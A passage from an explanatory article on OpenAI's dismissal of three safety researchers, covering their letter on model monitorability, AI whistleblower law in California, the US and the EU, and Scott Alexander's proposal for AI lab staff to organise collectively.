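Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks OpenAI was angry about the leak and dismissed some people close to the problem to make a point. His explanation fits the timing better than a plan to remove critics, since hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July statement and the company acted only after the leak. Balesni seems unsure. He wrote that part of him wishes it was "just a badly executed investigation", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A serious breach that OpenAI has kept private would also fit the timing, and outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the investigators' findings.

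### The letter and OpenAI's agreement

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also wanted clear rules on what contact with those groups the company allowed.

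OpenAI had told its staff in a memo the day before that it "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. On 9 October it said publicly that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", as CBS News quoted it in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. In the same statement it upheld the dismissals and denied that they had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

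OpenAI gave up almost nothing by agreeing. It had already promised a month earlier to admit auditors, and an industry-wide commitment doesn't restrict OpenAI until its rivals make one too. Understanding AI quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, in which the company acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning. If OpenAI reverses that decrease in a later model and loses some performance by doing so, the researchers will have won a concession that required OpenAI to give up something significant.

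OpenAI kept working with METR after the dismissals. In late October it announced a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

Anthropic made its rules clearer. Earlier in October it gave METR staff "employee-like access" and said that its employees should share information with them, except in categories it thought had a high risk of leaking, such as model architectures. An Anthropic researcher therefore knows in advance that she may tell METR about a bad test result but not about a new design. Such a rule would have spared Korbak and Balesni some guesswork but also forbidden the conversations about designs that mattered most to them.

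Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they set a deadline of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions. The Democrats were then in the minority and could not force OpenAI to reply. They won both houses of Congress five days after the letter, so their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

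The Democrats' letter, citing the New York Times, also says that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time, and they apparently did not act on the warning. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. Known attacks are easier to catch, but the result suggests that better monitoring could have made a difference. If so, the employees were right, and commercial deadlines outweighed their warning.

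### Whether colleagues became afraid to speak

The public evidence that current staff are frightened comes almost entirely from the three researchers. They wrote in their letter that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid. Korbak later said he was hearing from colleagues who no longer dared to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is in a position to know, but he also has a grievance, and he named nobody.

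Zvi noticed that nobody at OpenAI had commented. That could reflect fear, legal advice or loyalty to the company. Several former employees did speak out, but they no longer risked losing a job there. Better evidence of fear would be a fall in reports to OpenAI's internal hotline after October, or a statement from METR that OpenAI employees had become less willing to talk. If employees are afraid, the embedded evaluators that OpenAI promised in September could be less effective, because they depend partly on employees telling them where to look.

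OpenAI employees had other reasons to be cautious. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such a dismissal serves as a warning to everyone who remains, because almost nobody can prove that it was retaliation. It can therefore deter objections even when the company's stated reason is true.

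David Robinson probably left OpenAI before the October dismissals, so his resignation was probably not a protest against them. His essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October, two days after news of the dismissals broke, but Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, citing Business Insider, puts his departure in the previous week.

Robinson had led the writing of safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped draft OpenAI's rules on when a model is too risky to release. He objected to the company's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening safeguards. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

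Running OpenAI that way would delay every major product, and publicity was the only leverage Robinson had left. A spokesman replied that the company already pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days before the essay appeared, which gave the reply some support, but the company did not announce any change in how it works. Robinson thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the AI companies.

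### What the law protects

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tells an evaluator from an outside nonprofit that her company skipped a safety test that its published rules require. The company dismisses her for revealing confidential information. Four sets of rules might help her, but three protect only people who report to certain people or organizations, and the fourth depends mainly on what she complained about.

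| | Protected listeners or subject | Does it cover telling the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | a manager, a colleague with power to investigate, the state attorney general, federal authorities | no |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | federal agencies, Congress, people working for the company who can act on the report | probably not |
| EU whistleblower rules | the company's reporting channel, public authorities, and in some cases the public | not usually |
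| National Labor Relations Act | coworkers and many outsiders, if the subject is working conditions | probably not |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious AI accidents. A researcher who tests models would probably qualify, but one who trains them might not. To be protected, an employee who qualifies must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

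Sayidali and colleagues point out that ordinary whistleblower laws gave OpenAI's critics little protection in 2024 because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so skipping a promised test can now break the law. The researcher would have strong legal protection if she reported to California's attorney general. A company can weaken this protection by publishing vague rules, because skipping a test it never clearly promised is much harder to report as a violation.

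SB 53 might also cover some of what Korbak and Balesni did inside OpenAI, such as warning executives about monitoring. If they sued and showed that a protected warning had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That would make it hard for OpenAI to keep its reasons secret. But Korbak and Balesni would have difficulty showing that a general decline in monitorability is a specific danger.

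The proposed federal law would cover more people. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors at AI companies. They could report breaches of federal law, weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The researcher could report the skipped test to a federal agency or Congress even if no law required the test, provided she reasonably believed skipping it left such a danger unaddressed. Her lawyer might argue that an embedded evaluator counts as working for the company, but a court could easily disagree.

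The bill was still pending on 5 November. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session starts in January, a member will have to introduce it again. The incoming Democratic majorities seem eager to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but they may not have time for this bill.

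Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a House draft released in June. It would protect whistleblowers but override state rules on AI development for three years, as Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains. Depending on the final wording, it might replace parts of SB 53.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test them for serious risks, so a skipped test could be a breach. An employee in Dublin or Paris could report it inside the company or to a public authority, and could go to the press if the authority failed to act or the danger was imminent. If her employer then penalized her, it would have to prove that it had a reason other than her report. Telling the evaluator would be protected only if the company had made the evaluator part of its reporting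 channel. The researcher in San Francisco would probably struggle to use the directive.

The National Labor Relations Act protects concerted activity, in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions. They can take a grievance to outsiders, but only if it is about their own work. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the Act did not protect nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home, because they were worried about the residents and not about their own conditions. A researcher who fears that an untested model will harm the public is in a similar position.

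She would have a better case if she and two colleagues complained that impossible deadlines had made their team skip the test and work every weekend. Even then, the law might not excuse them for revealing trade secrets. If she runs the testing team and decides who does what, she is probably a supervisor, whom the act does not protect.

Her safest course is to tell a lawyer or a government official first. Federal trade secrets law gives her immunity if she does so in confidence to report a suspected breach of the law. The company could also remove the problem by telling staff that they may discuss skipped tests with the evaluator, which would protect her in that conversation more simply than any of the four laws. Anthropic's arrangement with METR appears to give staff this permission.

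Some legally protected ways of disclosing a problem are still risky. Alexander warns that employees often complain about a problem internally before disclosing it outside the company, which makes them easy to identify. He adds that companies check how often each person opened a leaked document. He recommends Psst, a nonprofit that gives technology workers confidential legal advice before they disclose anything or resign.

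### The plan to organise

Alexander's essay, published in November, sets out a plan for staff who want to stay and apply pressure together. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was already supporting interested employees and considering ways to do more. Alexander vouches for the organisers but gives no membership figures, so the group's influence is impossible to judge.

Alexander does not expect these employees to form certified unions. A certified union has to win a secret ballot, after which the company must bargain with it in good faith. He thinks researchers can manage without certification because they are hard to replace. If a dozen leading researchers threatened to walk out, he argues, their company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. An informal group could call itself a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

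Its demands would concern working conditions where possible, since those have the most legal protection. Alexander suggests asking for whistleblower rules, audits and staffing for safety teams. He also points out that automated AI research threatens researchers' jobs, which might bring in colleagues who have little interest in AI safety. A group could ask how much computing power safety work receives, or press a company to let in outside evaluators by a fixed date.

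He thinks staff who trust their executives also have reason to organise. A company's promise is more believable when people inside will investigate and protest if the company breaks it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February without visible organised opposition from its employees. A standing group could have made executives defend the change to their staff before announcing it, though it might not have saved the promise.

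The most ambitious part of the plan is for groups at rival companies to make matching commitments. Suppose OpenAI orders its researchers to adopt a design that makes models' reasoning harder to monitor, and says that Anthropic will use it first if they refuse. The OpenAI group asks the group at Anthropic whether its members would strike if Anthropic adopted the design. If they say yes, both companies can forgo the design with less fear of falling behind, which lowers C in the earlier bargaining rule.

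### How far the law supports the plan

Employees don't need a union to have legal protection, as Alexander says. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop. But his suggestion that two people standing behind a sign would be enough goes too far. The National Labor Relations Act protects group activity only when it concerns working conditions, and it excludes supervisors, as well as managers who set company policy. A scientist who assigns work to a large team may count as a supervisor. Many of the employees with the most leverage are probably less protected than their colleagues.

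Employees can call their group a "research council" or anything else, but a company may not run or finance a staff body that negotiates over working conditions. If executives offered to set up the council themselves, they could be breaking the same law that protects it.

As Alexander says, a company may not dismiss employees for an ordinary strike over working conditions, but since a 1938 Supreme Court decision it may hire permanent replacements. Replaced strikers remain employees, and those who offer to return without conditions have a right to suitable jobs as they open up. Alexander is wrong to say that the company can fire them because their jobs are filled. The right to return helps an engineer at a large, growing company more than a specialist whose only suitable job is gone. A company can't permanently replace employees who are striking over its illegal conduct, such as dismissing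 an organiser.

His example of researchers refusing to work on one design has a more serious problem, because American law generally protects people who stop work altogether, not people who stay on the payroll and refuse some of their tasks. OpenAI could probably discipline researchers who kept working on everything except that design. The "research strikes" that DeepMind staff considered would have the same problem in the United States.

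Alexander also thinks that a union would have made OpenAI more careful in October. A certified union might well have done so, because its contract could have required good cause for a dismissal. Its members could also have insisted on having a representative at an interview that might lead to discipline, a right that employees without a recognised union do not currently have. The informal group he recommends would have brought the three publicity and perhaps a strike, but not the right to a representative when security staff asked to see their phones.

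Alexander is right that antitrust law gives workers more freedom than companies. Congress exempted much ordinary labour organising in 1914 and strengthened the protection in 1932. But the exemption weakens when employers join in. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against an electricians' union that had helped local manufacturers and contractors keep competitors out of New York City. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be safer if they made their commitments independently of executives. If Altman and Amodei quietly used the two groups to arrange a delay, a court could treat the delay as an agreement between competitors. Alexander concedes in a footnote that his example may be on the edge of legality.

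Nobody knows whether a court would call a dispute over the design of a model a labour dispute. In 1982 the Supreme Court read the phrase broadly in a case about dockworkers who had refused to handle goods for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. It held that federal courts could not simply order them back to work. But in a second ruling that year, the Court found that the boycott had unlawfully harmed companies with no part in the dispute. That ruling might also apply to cloud engineers who refused to serve another company's AI lab.

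Alexander replies to most of these problems that researchers' scarcity matters more than the law. He argues that a company would hesitate to dismiss dozens of people worth tens of millions of dollars each, and that the attempt would be national news. OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against him, since it dismissed three respected safety researchers at once and kept to its decision through weeks of bad publicity. But his argument is about dismissing dozens of people who train models, and none of the three researchers' colleagues is known to have gone on strike for them.

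### What could stop staff from acting together

Striking costs employees much less than resigning. The researcher in the earlier example would give up $3 million, or two years of unvested shares, by leaving. If her shares only stopped vesting during a strike, she would lose about $29,000 a week. That could make many more people willing to join. But if the company replaced or dismissed her, she may lose as much as if she had resigned. Colleagues with large holdings also have reason to worry about a strike's effect on the share price.

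Staff also disagree about the risks. Wang estimated that the signatories of the July statement were 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier AI companies. A small group can still use its rights, but executives will consider how many of its members they need. Alexander hopes the threat of automation will widen support, and it probably would. But a company could satisfy employees who fear for their jobs by promising severance pay or guaranteed positions, and still automate research just as fast. A certified union can usually make an employer negotiate over how a business decision affects jobs, but not always over the decision itself.

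Companies outside an agreement are harder to deal with because, as Alexander acknowledges, Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design the two groups had refused. If such companies accounted for a third of the $5 billion loss in the earlier example, a delay would still cost about $1.7 billion, far more than the staff's $0.4 billion threat. Alexander hopes that an agreement between two workforces would give the industry or a government a standard to adopt. That is possible, but the US government had offered little support for the much vaguer request staff made in July.

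Alexander wants employees to organise quickly because automated AI research could begin to make them dispensable as early as 2027. He sees slow courts as an advantage, since a case over a borderline tactic might not be decided until it no longer matters. But a dismissed organiser would depend on the same courts, and on a labour board whose cases can take years, so AI systems might be doing her job by the time she won it back.
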